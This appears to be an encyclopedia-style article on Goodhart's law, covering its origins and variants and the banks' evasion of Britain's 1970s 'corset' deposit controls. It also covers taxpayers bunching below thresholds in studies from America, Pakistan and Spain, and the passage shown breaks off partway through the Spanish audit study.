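# Goodhart's law and the gaming of official indicators by adaptive agents

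## The law, its versions and four ways an indicator fails

According to Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England on monetary policy, put the idea into a paper in 1975. Most people know it in a later, shorter form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In that form it has spread beyond central banking to writing about schools, hospitals, scientific publishing and the training of AI systems.

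In the situations people associate with Goodhart's law, somebody (a government, a firm, the designer of a learning program) wants something that is hard to observe, the goal, and judges or rewards others by something easier to count, the indicator. A school inspector, for example, wants children to learn and counts exam passes. The people, firms or learning programs being judged are adaptive agents, meaning that they change their behaviour in response to how someone judges them. An agent that raises the indicator without a matching improvement in the goal is gaming the indicator, whether or not the agent breaks a rule.

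### Sydney, 1975

Goodhart stated the law at a Conference in Monetary Economics that the Reserve Bank of Australia held in Sydney in July 1975: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." This was a side remark in a paper mainly about Britain's troubles under the system of monetary control that it adopted in 1971. Goodhart republished the paper as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984).

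Goodhart made the remark because of a pattern he saw across countries, which he described in a later note, *Goodhart's law*. In the early 1970s central banks began to target a monetary aggregate, the total of certain kinds of money, such as cash plus some types of bank deposit. Each country tended to choose the aggregate that had so far kept the most stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. This alone proved little, because an oil shock, a jump in inflation and a property boom and bust had come in between, and any of them might have upset a statistical relationship from calmer years. But Goodhart was struck that in most countries the worst breakdown affected the aggregate the central bank had targeted.

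Goodhart never made large claims for the law. The same note describes it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis. Radix UK's *Big data* reports him telling an interviewer that he is better known for one line in a speech than for perhaps hundreds of serious articles. In the memoir, he calls the law a "jocular footnote" and rewords it to say that when a government tries to rely on a regularity, it "will collapse", dropping the earlier "tend to".

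### From a regularity to a measure

The original sentence is about a regularity, which is a relationship between two quantities. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, uses wedding rings as an example. Ring sales in April are correlated with weddings in June and, more loosely, with births a year or so later. The correlation is real, but it depends on the customs of the time when the figures were gathered. If a government restricts ring sales to slow population growth, couples will marry without rings or have children without marrying. The count of rings sold will still be accurate, but it will no longer be correlated with births.

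Two decades after Sydney, writers not particularly concerned with monetary questions reworded the law. In a 1996 chapter on the history of accountability, Keith Hoskin stated it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later, in *'Improving ratings'*, an article on the spread of audit through British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern credited Hoskin with the idea and phrased it more smoothly: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her sentence now circulates under Goodhart's name.

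People can apply the new wording to a hospital waiting list or a police force without knowing any economics, and it draws attention to the people being measured, who hardly figure in the 1975 sentence. It also covers a kind of failure that the original doesn't fit well. Strathern's own example was the 2.1, the upper-second-class degree that British employers commonly ask for. The more everyone expects a 2.1, the less useful it is for distinguishing between students, even if every student has honestly learned more.

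The popular version also loses some meaning. "Good measure" doesn't specify what the measure is good for, which hides the fact that two separate things might go wrong. The count might become inaccurate, or it might stay accurate but stop tracking the goal, as the ring count did. "Target" is also narrower than "control purposes". A tax office that uses a formula to decide whom to audit hasn't set anyone a target, but taxpayers who work out the formula can still respond to it. The 1975 sentence also starts from an observed regularity, which had to exist before anyone could spoil it. People often invoke the popular version against measures that were never much good, when the proper complaint is that somebody chose the measure badly.

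### Campbell, Lucas and Danielsson

Three other statements travel with Goodhart's, and writers often treat them as the same law. Each contains a claim that the others lack.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, came to the subject through evaluating social programmes. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. The published text gives two "pessimistic laws": the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's distinctive claim is that the process itself gets worse, whereas in Goodhart's version a central bank loses a useful relationship.

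Campbell drew on the sociologist Jerome Skolnick to describe what happened when American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including some that Skolnick believed the burglar had not committed. This raised the clearance rate but made justice worse. Another of Campbell's examples was Soviet nail factories, which made the largest nails when planners judged them by weight and the smallest when planners judged them by number. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but one of his comparisons comes close to a test. In Chicago, elaborate precautions protected the vote and very few protected the census, yet people trusted the census figures and suspected the voting figures. Campbell thought they were right, because votes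 decided jobs, money and power, while politicians had for decades ignored the census even when drawing electoral districts.

Jeff Rodamar argued in the magazine *Significance* in 2018 that Campbell's law came before Goodhart's, because formulations of it go back to 1969. Jerome Ravetz, in a 1971 book on the social problems of science, had also described how skilled people serve their own ends when a task has subtle goals, but he did not present this as a law. The dates favour Campbell on the point that using an indicator corrupts it, and the popular sentence about measures and targets is closer to his law than to what Goodhart said in Sydney. Goodhart's claim to have come first looks safer on the narrower point that a correlation fails when a policymaker relies on it.

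Robert Lucas's 1976 critique is about using estimates of how people behaved under one policy to forecast what they would do under another. Lucas objected that people choose their behaviour partly in response to the current policy, so the estimate stops being reliable when the policy changes. Suppose households spent most of every past tax cut because the cuts were permanent. A government that expects them to spend as much of a one-off rebate will overestimate spending. The forecast fails because the policy changed, even though there was no target or score for anyone to game.

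Unlike Goodhart, Lucas also proposed a remedy. As Steele explains it, the forecaster should work out how rational people would react to the new policy, and so base the analysis on relationships that a change of policy would not alter. The forecast may still be wrong, but for other reasons. Steele calls Goodhart's law the more pessimistic of the two and suspects Goodhart of overstating it for effect. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart grants that Lucas had the deeper analysis but thinks his own law is more general, because the authorities respond to a target too. Once officials have announced a target, they want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own conduct or go easy on a firm that they can see is manipulating the figures.

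Jon Danielsson, a financial economist, added a corollary in 2002: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." A risk model is a statistical forecast of how much a bank might lose, fitted to market prices from a time when banks were acting on many different views. If regulators then require banks to hold less of whatever the model rates as risky, many banks will sell the same assets on the same day, and their selling will move the prices that the model was meant to forecast. This can happen even if every bank obeys the rule. Danielsson's corollary adds that the damage comes from many agents reacting alike to a single number and would be slight if only one of them did.

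"Law" is too strong a word for what Goodhart described as a tendency ("will tend to"), and some indicators seem to resist it. Campbell named two, the American census and the cost-of-living index, as relatively immune to distortion, even though the index was already in regular use for decisions. He urged people to study the institutions behind them. The cases that follow, from bank deposits to simulated regulators, test when the tendency holds. That depends partly on which of several things breaks the link between indicator and goal.

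### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four ways an indicator fails. In their basic set-up, a regulator cannot see the goal, so it admits only cases where the indicator reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold is one way to increase the optimisation pressure, which is how hard an agent or a selection process pushes the indicator upwards. They warn that their categories do not match what Goodhart, Campbell or Lucas had in mind, since nobody had set out the older laws formally.

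The regressional mechanism needs nothing more than an imperfect indicator. A firm that hires the applicants with the best test scores will also, without meaning to, hire the ones who had a lucky day. Write the indicator as M = G + N, where G is the goal and N is noise, and let the two be independent, each following a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Now somebody turns up with a reading of 2. Nothing in the set-up distinguishes G from N except the label, so on average each must supply half of the reading, and the expected goal is 1. The general formula for independent normal variables with mean 0 agrees:

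expected G, given M = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N))

If the goal and the noise each have a variance of 1, the expected goal is half the indicator's reading. If the variance of the noise is 3 instead, the expected goal is a quarter of the reading, so a reading of 2 implies an expected goal of only 0.5. The remaining 1.5 is the expected discrepancy between the indicator and the goal.

The same arithmetic shows what selection does to a correlation. If the regulator admits everyone with a reading of 2 or more, about 8 per cent of the population gets in. Their average reading is 2.64 and their average goal is 1.32. Across the whole population the correlation between indicator and goal is 0.71; among those admitted it is about 0.37. A researcher who looked only at the admitted group might conclude that the indicator had been spoiled, when in fact nobody had responded to anything. Manheim and Garrabrant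 regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact indicator. It is also fairly mild, at least with normal noise, because a higher reading still means a higher expected goal all the way up. (Other kinds of noise can behave worse, and there is a mathematical literature on when.)

Regression to the mean may partly explain Goodhart's observation about central banks. They chose the aggregate with the best record, and a good record reflects both real stability and luck. Luck does not carry over, so the chosen aggregate should have become somewhat less reliable even if no bank or depositor had changed its behaviour. This could explain why its reliability fell the most, but not why it would end up less reliable than the aggregates they had passed over.

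In the extremal mechanism, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer applies. Wind speed, for instance, varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule learned at low altitude fails higher up. The mechanism can also operate when the relationship is the same everywhere but the regulator's model of it is too simple. Suppose the goal equals x − x²/20, where x is the indicator. Between 0 and 2 this is almost a straight line, and an analyst with data from that range could reasonably conclude that the goal is about equal to x. But the goal peaks at 5 when x = 10 and is back to zero at x = 20. Pushing the indicator past 10 therefore lowers the goal, whereas regressional error with normal noise only leaves the goal short of what the indicator predicted.

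The causal mechanism arises when a regulator intervenes to change cases, rather than selecting among existing ones, and the intervention breaks the link between indicator and goal. For example, someone might use a model of local winds to decide where to build windmills, then build so many that they alter the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where a regulator can intervene. The first is a shared cause. A teacher who drills pupils in general exam technique changes one of the reasons their scores on two tests were correlated, and the scores will probably correlate less afterwards. The second is an intermediate step between goal and indicator. If the regulator fixes that step, the indicator no longer gives information about the goal. The third is the indicator itself, which the regulator can set directly, like a teacher who alters the grades. Steele's government did this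 when it restricted wedding rings to reduce births. The windmill builder might understand the wind perfectly well and still make this kind of mistake by failing to think ahead.

The adversarial mechanism involves other agents with their own goals. The usual example is the bounty that British officials in colonial India supposedly offered for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras and kill them for the money. Manheim and Garrabrant also use the word "supposed". In their terms, the breeders found an additional cause of the indicator, which the officials had treated as constant or never noticed, and increased it.

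An agent can exploit an indicator even when nobody has offered it a reward. Suppose a city buys whichever buses do best in a road test, and the results depend partly on real quality and partly on quirks of the test. A parts maker who knows this can concentrate on supplying the models that the test overrates. The city then buys overrated buses containing the maker's parts, without the maker having bribed anyone or falsified anything.

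This fourth mechanism differs from the other three because an adversary has to work through one of them, by amplifying noise, pushing the system into unfamiliar conditions or interfering with causes. The adversary also looks for the weak point on purpose. How far an agent goes depends largely on the manipulation cost, which is the money, effort or risk needed to shift the indicator by a given amount. If breeding a cobra had cost more than the bounty, people would have had less reason to breed them.

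### Three responses to an indicator

Agents can get a better reading in different ways. Suppose an environmental agency wants a clean river and judges a factory by the waste in its main outfall pipe. The factory's managers can treat the waste, which improves both the reading and the river. They can send the waste through another pipe that nobody monitors, so that the reading at the main pipe is low and accurate but the river is as dirty as before. Or they can change nothing and write a smaller number in the log.

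The agency was hoping for real improvement. Moving activity to where nobody counts it and filing a false report are both gaming, but they need different remedies. Wider monitoring can detect discharge diverted to a previously unmonitored pipe, but it does nothing about a falsified log. An inspector who checks the log against the monitored pipe will find the false entries but won't detect discharge diverted elsewhere.

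Campbell's cases fit these categories fairly well. Some police forces put off recording complaints until they had solved them, which is false reporting. Staff at an employment office, rated by the number of people they placed in jobs, concentrated on the easiest clients. Those placements were genuine, but the staff neglected the people who most needed help, who did not show up in the figure. The trial of contract teaching in Texarkana, which paid a company according to gains in test scores, is harder to classify. The contractors taught pupils the answers to the questions on the final test. The pupils gave those answers themselves, so the scores were not invented, and the contractors argued that they had agreed only to raise scores on that test. Most people still called it a scandal. It probably belongs with the employment office, since what the pupils failed to learn lay outside the test.

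All three responses look alike to the agency because each produces a better number. To tell them apart, the agency needs a second source of information, preferably one that the agent has no reason or no means to influence. A water sample from further downstream would show that something was wrong with the factory's figures, though not whether the managers had diverted the waste or lied about it. In Texarkana an outside evaluator uncovered the problem, and in a later trial in Seattle the teachers' union, which had its own reasons to look closely, acted as the watchdog.

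## British banks and the money supply target, 1973–1982

Britain was struggling to control the growth of bank deposits when Goodhart spoke in Sydney, and it continued to struggle for years. In July 1976 the government, which wanted to lower inflation, published its first target for growth in the money supply. From that December the target applied to an indicator called sterling M3, which is the notes and coin that the public holds plus the sterling deposits of British residents at British banks. Economists call this broad money because it includes large interest-bearing deposits that companies hold as investments. A narrower measure, M1, covers cash and deposits that people can spend at once.

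### Why the authorities watched broad money

The connection between money and inflation runs through velocity, which is national income in pounds divided by the stock of money. It follows from this definition that, roughly,

growth of national income in pounds = growth of money + growth of velocity

If the money supply grows by 10 per cent, output grows by 2 per cent and velocity is steady, inflation is about 8 per cent. If velocity instead falls by 5 per cent, inflation is only about 3 per cent. A money target is therefore a poor guide to inflation unless velocity is steady or at least predictable.

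In his April 1976 Budget, the Labour chancellor, Denis Healey, said that the money supply should not grow faster than national income in money terms. Hotson (2010), then a junior economist at the Bank of England, recalls in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* that officials wanted money to grow a little more slowly than incomes and implicitly assumed a fairly steady velocity. They had no equation to back this up, and two Bank economists who looked for one reported internally in 1977 that there was "no obvious simple, single equation, demand for M3 balances".

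The attraction of sterling M3 lay in an accounting identity:

growth in sterling M3 = government borrowing − government debt sold outside the banks + sterling bank lending + net flows from abroad

When a bank makes a loan, it creates a deposit in the borrower's account. When a pension fund buys a bond from the government, the deposit it pays with disappears. These accounting links gave officials several ways to influence the money supply, and they tied the money target to the government's deficit. Hotson calls the whole regime "a conceit intended to shackle the state's spending bureaucracies".

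The money figure also mattered because investors watched it. Davies (2012), in *The Evolution of British Monetarism*, traces how stockbrokers learned from 1968 on to read the money figures for clues to interest rates. If money was growing faster than the authorities wanted, rates would probably rise. Investors could use the figures this way without agreeing on how money affected the economy, as long as they believed the authorities cared about it. Healey later wrote, in a memoir that Hotson quotes, that he published the targets "largely to placate the financial markets".

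### How the corset worked

The Bank of England was trying to slow the growth of bank lending before there was a published money supply target. In 1973 lending to the private sector grew by 33 per cent and M3, a measure of broad money that included residents' foreign currency deposits, grew by 28 per cent, while M1 grew by less than 6 per cent. These figures come from *The supplementary special deposits scheme* (1982), the Bank's review of how it responded.

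Companies could draw on their overdrafts more or less as they liked, at interest rates that the banks were slow to change. To fund the lending, banks bid for large deposits in the wholesale money market, where rates moved quickly. When the wholesale rate rose above the overdraft rate, as it sometimes did, a company could profit by borrowing money and depositing it again, which bankers called round tripping. A company that borrowed £1 million at 13 per cent and deposited it at 14 would earn £10,000 a year, and the recorded money supply would rise by £1 million although nobody had bought anything or planned to.

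On 17 December 1973 the Bank announced the supplementary special deposits scheme, which soon had the nickname "the corset". It limited the growth of each bank's interest-bearing eligible liabilities, essentially its interest-bearing sterling deposits. A bank that exceeded the limit had to place money with the Bank of England, which paid no interest on it. From November 1974 the required deposit was 5 per cent of any excess up to 3 per cent, 25 per cent of the part between 3 and 5 per cent, and 50 per cent of everything above that. (In the first months the higher rates had started sooner, at 1 and 3 per cent.)

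The top rate was severe. If a bank pays 14 per cent for its deposits and has no other costs or reserve requirements, in the lowest band it can lend £95 of each extra £100 and must charge borrowers 14.7 per cent to break even. In the middle band it can lend £75 and must charge 18.7 per cent. In the top band it can lend only £50 and must charge 28 per cent.

The Bank imposed the corset three times. The first period ran until February 1975 and allowed deposits to grow by 8 per cent over six months before any penalty. The second, from November 1976 to August 1977, allowed 3 per cent over six months. The third began in June 1978 and lasted two years, with an allowance of 4 per cent up to the autumn of 1978 and 1 per cent a month after that. Banks paid little in penalties for most of this time, but the total rose from £28 million in January 1980 to £456 million in July. Eleven of the 47 banks paying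 in July had reached the top band.

### Where the lending went

One way around the corset was through the discount houses, specialised firms that were exempt from it. They took very short-term money from banks and held bills and government debt. Banks had to keep 12.5 per cent of their eligible liabilities in reserve assets, which included secured money that they could call back from a discount house on demand. A bank with more reserve assets than it needed could relabel some of this money as no longer callable on demand, and the rules then let it subtract that money from its controlled deposits. The discount house could also use bank money to buy commercial bills from the banks, which moved lending off their books. These transactions reduced controlled deposits without changing the public's deposits or borrowing.

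This route had limits. Banks eventually ran out of spare reserve assets, and each discount house could hold private-sector and certain other assets worth at most twenty times its capital and reserves. The Bank found that banks paid significant penalties only when both limits were close. The relabelling also opened a gap between the deposits that the corset controlled and sterling M3, the government's target, because it lowered only the former. Sterling M3 generally grew faster than controlled deposits while the corset was on, and the gap tended to close when it was off.

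Banks could lower both numbers by using the bill market. Suppose one company wanted to borrow £1 million and another had £1 million to deposit. Normally the bank would take the deposit and make the loan. Under the corset it could instead guarantee, or "accept", a bill in which the borrower promised to pay £1 million on a set date. The second company bought the bill, which was almost as safe and easy to sell as a certificate of deposit. The borrower got its money and the bank earned a fee. The bank had only a contingent liability, which did not appear on its balance sheet, so the figures included neither a deposit nor a loan. The Bank of England thought that some corporate customers could make the switch at minimal cost, and the penalty worked out above was large enough to make it worthwhile.

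Bankers called the stock of such bills held outside the banking system the "bill leak". The Bank could estimate it fairly well, and its estimates rose when the corset was imposed and fell when it was lifted.

| Corset in force | Bill leak at or before the start | Peak or end of period | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1973 to February 1975 | £350 million | £500 million | £320 million (late 1976) |
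| November 1976 to August 1977 | £320 million | £430 million | £150 million (early 1978) |
| June 1978 to June 1980 | £150 million | nearly £2,700 million | under £500 million |

The banks also used smaller loopholes. The scheme exempted small banks, which grew disproportionately in the third period, and some banking groups appear to have shifted business to exempt subsidiaries. Some banks may have got customers to borrow elsewhere over the one day a month when the authorities took the figures. Because the corset limited growth from a base, a bank that expected it to return had a reason to inflate its base. Between July 1977 and June 1978, with the corset off, controlled deposits grew by 21 per cent and sterling M3 by 14 per cent. The Bank responded by backdating the base for the third period to between November 1977 and April 1978.

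In October 1979 the new Conservative government abolished exchange controls, which had limited British residents' banking abroad. One British company could then deposit sterling in Paris or Luxembourg, and another could borrow it there. The Governor of the Bank of England asked British banks not to avoid the corset by booking business offshore. He could not ask the same of foreign banks, and the Bank recognised that the request could not be a lasting solution.

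The Bank considered stopping the bill leak by counting the bills, either in the corset or in the definition of money, but decided against it. It reasoned that large companies might then issue bills without a bank's guarantee, or lend directly to each other, and that nobody would be able to measure the result. It chose to tolerate the leak so that it could still be measured, and published the figures from September 1979. Market analysts used them to add the leak back to sterling M3.

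In its review, the Bank still judged the corset largely effective in containing wholesale deposits and round tripping. Wholesale rates fell relative to the banks' lending rates in all three periods, as intended. But the Bank admitted that it could not isolate the corset's effect, because each time the corset came with other measures, such as higher interest rates or public spending cuts.

### The release, 1980

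Between mid-February and June 1980, recorded growth in sterling M3 was only slightly above the target range of 7 to 11 per cent a year. The Bank of England's *Economic commentary* of September 1980 explained that officials had known this figure was an understatement. Over the same months the bill leak had grown by an amount equivalent to more than 2 per cent of sterling M3 at an annual rate. Early in July, with a recession deepening, the authorities nevertheless cut their minimum lending rate from 17 to 16 per cent.

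The corset ended in June. Sterling M3 grew by 5 per cent in banking July, the month to the middle of July, and the Bank estimated another 3 per cent for August. On those figures, sterling M3 had grown more in two months than the minimum target for the whole year.

Some of this was existing business returning to the banks' books. The bill leak, meaning the private sector's holdings of bank bills, shrank by about £1 billion in July while private deposits rose by £3 billion, so returning bills can explain at most about a third of the month's rise. Sterling lending abroad also jumped, probably because banks took back business they had been doing offshore, but the Bank could not say how much this added. A broader measure, PSL1, provides a check because it counted the private sector's bank bills alongside its deposits, so switches between the two did not affect it. Between February and July, PSL1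 grew at an annual rate of 21.2 per cent, not far below the 23.3 per cent for sterling M3.

In December the Labour MP Austin Mitchell asked the Treasury how fast the money supply had grown in the seven months to September. The minister Nigel Lawson gave an annual rate of 23.4 per cent, but said that the end of the corset had inflated it and that underlying growth was "probably around 19 per cent" (Hansard, 1980). The banks' manoeuvres had hidden some of the growth before June and exaggerated it afterwards. On Lawson's numbers, this distortion accounts for about a third of the overshoot above the 11 per cent limit. The government would have missed its target even without the distortion, since Lawson's estimate of underlying growth was still 8 points over the limit, and he had every reason to want a low figure because he had helped to design the government's monetary strategy.

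Officials then had to decide whether to raise the target to allow for the returning business. Leaving it unchanged would tighten policy unintentionally, but if they raised it, consistency seemed to require a matching adjustment for the period when the corset had held down the money supply figure, and another for the end of exchange controls. They made no explicit adjustment to the target.

### Did targeting break the relationship?

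The bill leak is good evidence that banks and their customers respond to a control, because it rose each time the corset was in force and fell each time it was lifted, which is hard to explain otherwise. Goodhart's law is the further claim that the relation between money and incomes breaks down because the authorities rely on it. That is much harder to show, partly because of the dates.

Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, using income, prices and interest rates to explain how much money people held. He then checked the equations against the next ten quarters. Actual growth of M3 exceeded the forecast in nine of them, and in eight the error was more than twice the normal margin. For M1, only two of the ten errors were that large. The equation for broad money had therefore failed by early 1974,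 more than two years before Healey published a target, and most of its errors came before the first corset.

Hacche blamed deregulation. In September 1971 the authorities had abolished ceilings on bank lending, and the big banks had given up their agreement to pay a common deposit rate. The banks began to compete for wholesale deposits. Companies found bank deposits more attractive and held more of them at any given level of income. M3 grew by about 75 per cent between the third quarter of 1971 and the first quarter of 1974, while M1, which excluded those deposits, grew by about 20 per cent. Something similar had happened in Canada after a banking reform in 1967.

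This counts against a simple version of the law, but less than it seems to. The money supply may already have been an object of policy. Healey wrote that the Bank and the Treasury had worked to undisclosed targets since 1973, and Davies reports that historians disagree about whether there was an unpublished objective from 1971. Deregulation is also only partly a rival explanation. Hacche describes how the old lending ceilings had pushed business out of the banks and into other channels, and how removing them brought it back. On that account, the surge of 1971 to 1973 came partly from lifting controls that had worked like the later corset, and the stable relation of the 1960s had lasted only while the ceilings were in place.

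M1 provides a comparison within Britain, since the government did not target it in the 1970s. Richard Coghlan's *A transactions demand for money* (1978) recorded the failure of the older equations after 1971, but Hotson describes Coghlan's own equations for M1 as reasonably stable through the decade. That stability fits Goodhart's law, but the M1 equations also failed when banks began paying interest on current accounts. A colleague of Hotson's who updated them in 1982 concluded that they had become "useless for policy". A change in what banks offered could evidently make a money measure unreliable whether or not anyone had been using it to guide policy.

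By the mid-1980s economists had begun treating Goodhart's offhand remark as a hypothesis to test. Evans (1985), in *Money, Output and Goodhart's Law*, applied it to American data on money and output. The Federal Reserve used money growth targets seriously for a time, then came to ignore them after money's earlier relationships with output and prices had collapsed. The United States deregulated deposit interest in the same years, which makes the cause of the collapse hard to identify, much as in Britain.

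A comparison of countries looks more promising, because each central bank targeted some measures of money and left others alone. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, reports Andersen's finding that in each country the targeted measure had a different relation to the economy from the untargeted ones. The discussion paper took this as a sign that people respond differently to a measure once it is a target. But a difference does not show that the relation broke down, and the targeted measures might have differed anyway, since central banks did not choose them at random. Andersen's study, *The stability of money demand functions* (1985), was mainly about whether people hold more or less money than they want in the short run. It did not challenge the idea that long-run demand for money is stable.

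Other economists denied that the demand for money had broken down. Hendry and Ericsson (1989), in *An Econometric Analysis of UK Money Demand In Monetary Trends*, reworked annual British data that Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz had assembled. They used an error-correction model, in which the yearly change in people's money holdings depends partly on how far those holdings have drifted from their long-run level. The model's coefficients stayed constant from 1878 to 1975. Ericsson, Hendry and Prestwich (1997), in *The Demand for Broad Money in the United Kingdom, 1878-1993*, extended the model through the years of targets, the corset and deregulation, and the coefficients remained constant.

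The extension depends on correctly measuring deregulation and the opportunity cost of money, which is the return people give up by holding money instead of other assets. Suppose the return on other assets rises from 8 to 12 per cent while the interest on bank deposits rises from nothing to 10. The opportunity cost of holding money falls from 8 to 2 per cent, so people will hold more of it. An equation that includes only the return on other assets would predict that they hold less. Taylor, in *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money* (1987), made a similar correction for sterling M3 by including the interest on new high-interest chequing accounts. The resulting equation showed no break at the 1971 reforms and forecast well from 1981 to 1985. Hendry and Ericsson, in *Modeling the Demand for Narrow Money in the United Kingdom* (1990), also found constant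 equations for M1 in both Britain and the United States.

If these results are right, people's behaviour was steadier than the failed equations suggested. A Bank of England paper, *The long run determination of the UK monetary aggregates*, partly supports this, because it found that income, prices and a single interest rate could not account for the major movements in any of the measures. But a stable equation found afterwards would not have made the targets workable, because nobody in 1979 could have included the interest rate on an account that banks had not yet invented. Hendry and Ericsson's equation is also constant only if it takes current prices as given, and they concluded that it is a model of money and not of prices. It may be useful for predicting how much money people will hold after prices rise by 10 per cent, but not for working out how a chancellor could stop the rise.

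Oil and recession also disturbed the relation between sterling M3 and inflation in 1980. High interest rates and the rising price of North Sea oil pushed up the pound, which restrained import prices and squeezed British manufacturers. Companies in difficulty borrowed more from their banks, partly to pay the higher interest. This raised sterling M3 while output fell and price increases slowed. That autumn, the Bank of England observed that money had outgrown its targets, yet the economy had plainly come under pressure. Banks had made these loans without disguising anything, and the resulting rise in sterling M3 had little to do with future inflation.

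The corset clearly diverted business, though the evidence that the target by itself destroyed a stable relation is fairly weak. Deregulation had upset broad money before the targets began, and there may never have been a simple relation reliable enough to guide policy. The government published its last broad money target in 1986. Ten years later the Bank of England's *Understanding broad money* described a monitoring range of 3 to 9 per cent for growth in a successor measure, M4, which officials by then used alongside many other indicators to assess future spending and inflation.

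## Taxpayers, thresholds and audit selection

Like the Bank of England when it ran the corset, a tax authority has to rely on figures supplied by those it oversees. It aims to collect what each person or firm owes on their true income, but it can't observe that income. Individuals report their income, and firms report their turnover (total sales), costs and remaining profit. Officials use these indicators to calculate the tax bill and to decide whom to audit, since a firm with large sales and hardly any profit looks suspicious.

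Third parties, meaning employers, banks or customers, report some kinds of income to the tax authority. An employee whose employer reports every payslip can hide little of that pay, but nobody reports a plumber's cash jobs. DiGregorio and Paradisi (2022) note that taxpayers in Italy and Denmark may well fail to declare more than 40 per cent of the personal income that no third party reports.

### How bunching reveals a response

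A single false tax return usually looks like an honest one, but gaming is easier to see across thousands of returns if the tax rules contain a threshold. Without a threshold, the number of taxpayers changes gradually from one income level to the next. If many more people than expected report incomes just on the favourable side of a threshold, a pattern economists call bunching, they are probably responding to it.

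Suppose a country taxes a person's whole income at 10 per cent if they earn up to £44,000 and at 12 per cent if they earn more. Someone on £44,000 pays £4,400 and keeps £39,600. Someone on £44,001 pays £5,280 and keeps about £38,721. One more pound of income adds £880 to the tax bill, which makes this threshold a notch. A person has to earn £45,000 before they keep £39,600 again. Anybody who reports an income between £44,000 and £45,000 would have more money left if they reported exactly £44,000, so economists call this range the dominated region.

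To measure the response, an economist first estimates the distribution without the notch, usually by fitting a smooth curve to the incomes further away and extending it across the threshold. Say the curve predicts 200 taxpayers in each £1,000 band of income, but the records show 600 between £43,000 and £44,000. The excess is 400 people, who would have filled the two bands from £44,000 to £46,000. In general,

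width of the range that people left = excess number of people / number expected per pound of income

Here the width is 400 / 0.2 = £2,000, assuming everyone in the range moved. If the records show 120 people still reporting incomes in the dominated region, where the curve predicts 200, then 60 per cent have not responded, even though it costs them money. They may not know the rule, or they may be unable to change their income. If the same is true further up, the 400 who moved are only 40 per cent of those who had a reason to. They must then have come from a wider range of £2,000 / 0.4 = £5,000, which is how far the response would reach if nothing held people back.

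The method depends on the smooth curve, which describes a distribution that nobody has observed. People also like round numbers, so a cluster at £50,000 might have nothing to do with tax. The best check is a change in the rules, because bunching caused by tax should move when the threshold moves or disappear when the threshold is removed.

### Kinks in America, notches in Pakistan

Most income taxes have kinks instead of notches. At a kink, only the marginal rate, the rate on the next pound, changes. If the 12 per cent rate in the example applied only to income above £44,000, someone earning £44,000 would pay 12 pence in tax on the next pound instead of 10, and few people would go to much trouble to avoid that.

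Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, looked for bunching at the kinks in the American income tax. He found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low earners that grows with their earnings up to a point and then levels off, but only among the self-employed. Employees can get the same credit, but their employers report their wages to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and Saez showed that a simple model of tax evasion could explain the pattern. He also found bunching where income tax begins, but not at any other kink. In an earlier version of the paper, he found more bunching among people who itemised their deductions and so had more entries on the return to adjust.

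Pakistan gave its taxpayers much stronger incentives. It taxed a person's whole income at a single rate that rose with each bracket, so the total tax bill jumped at each threshold, creating a "notch". In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, Kleven and Waseem (2013) studied the records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return between 2006 and 2009. They found sharp bunching below every notch and too few people above it, especially among the self-employed. Yet about 90 per cent of wage earners and between 50 and 80 per cent of the self-employed in dominated regions, where earning less would have left them with more after tax, stayed there.

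Many of the people who stayed seem not to have understood the rule, so honesty probably isn't the main reason they stayed. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012), an earlier version of the study, Kleven and Waseem found that people were more likely to report a dominated income if they had never filed before or had made the same mistake in the past.

The same version puts the elasticity of income for the self-employed at about 0.1 to 0.3, so if they could keep 10 per cent more of each extra rupee, they would report only 1 to 3 per cent more income. The bunching was large because the notches were so steep. In 2008 the government let wage earners choose an alternative schedule that had kinks in place of notches. The bunching at the old notches disappeared, and the new kinks produced no statistically significant bunching. A government can therefore greatly reduce gaming at a threshold by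 making the tax rise gradually, without catching anyone.

The exact elasticities are less certain than the bunching itself. In *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, Anagol, Davids and colleagues model taxpayers who get only occasional chances to change their income, which spreads the bunching out. They warn that the usual methods may then give elasticities that are too low, with too much confidence. They also report that people and firms in South African records appear to treat the kink where tax begins as if it were a notch. This may help explain why Saez found bunching where tax begins in the American schedule but not at higher brackets.

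### Staying under the auditors' threshold in Spain

In 1995 Spain set up a special unit to monitor firms with an annual turnover above €6 million. Firms above and below this threshold faced the same tax rates, paperwork and computer checks, but the unit had more auditors per firm, and they were on average better qualified and more experienced. A firm that evaded tax was therefore more likely to be caught if its turnover was above the threshold. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, call this a notch in enforcement.

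The study used accounts filed from 1995 to 2007, which covered about 80 per cent of firms with a turnover between €3 million and €9 million. It drew the smooth curve without the data in a range that began at €5.7 million, where the bunching became visible. It raised the top of that range in steps until the number of firms missing above the threshold roughly matched the excess below it, which happened at €6.53 million.

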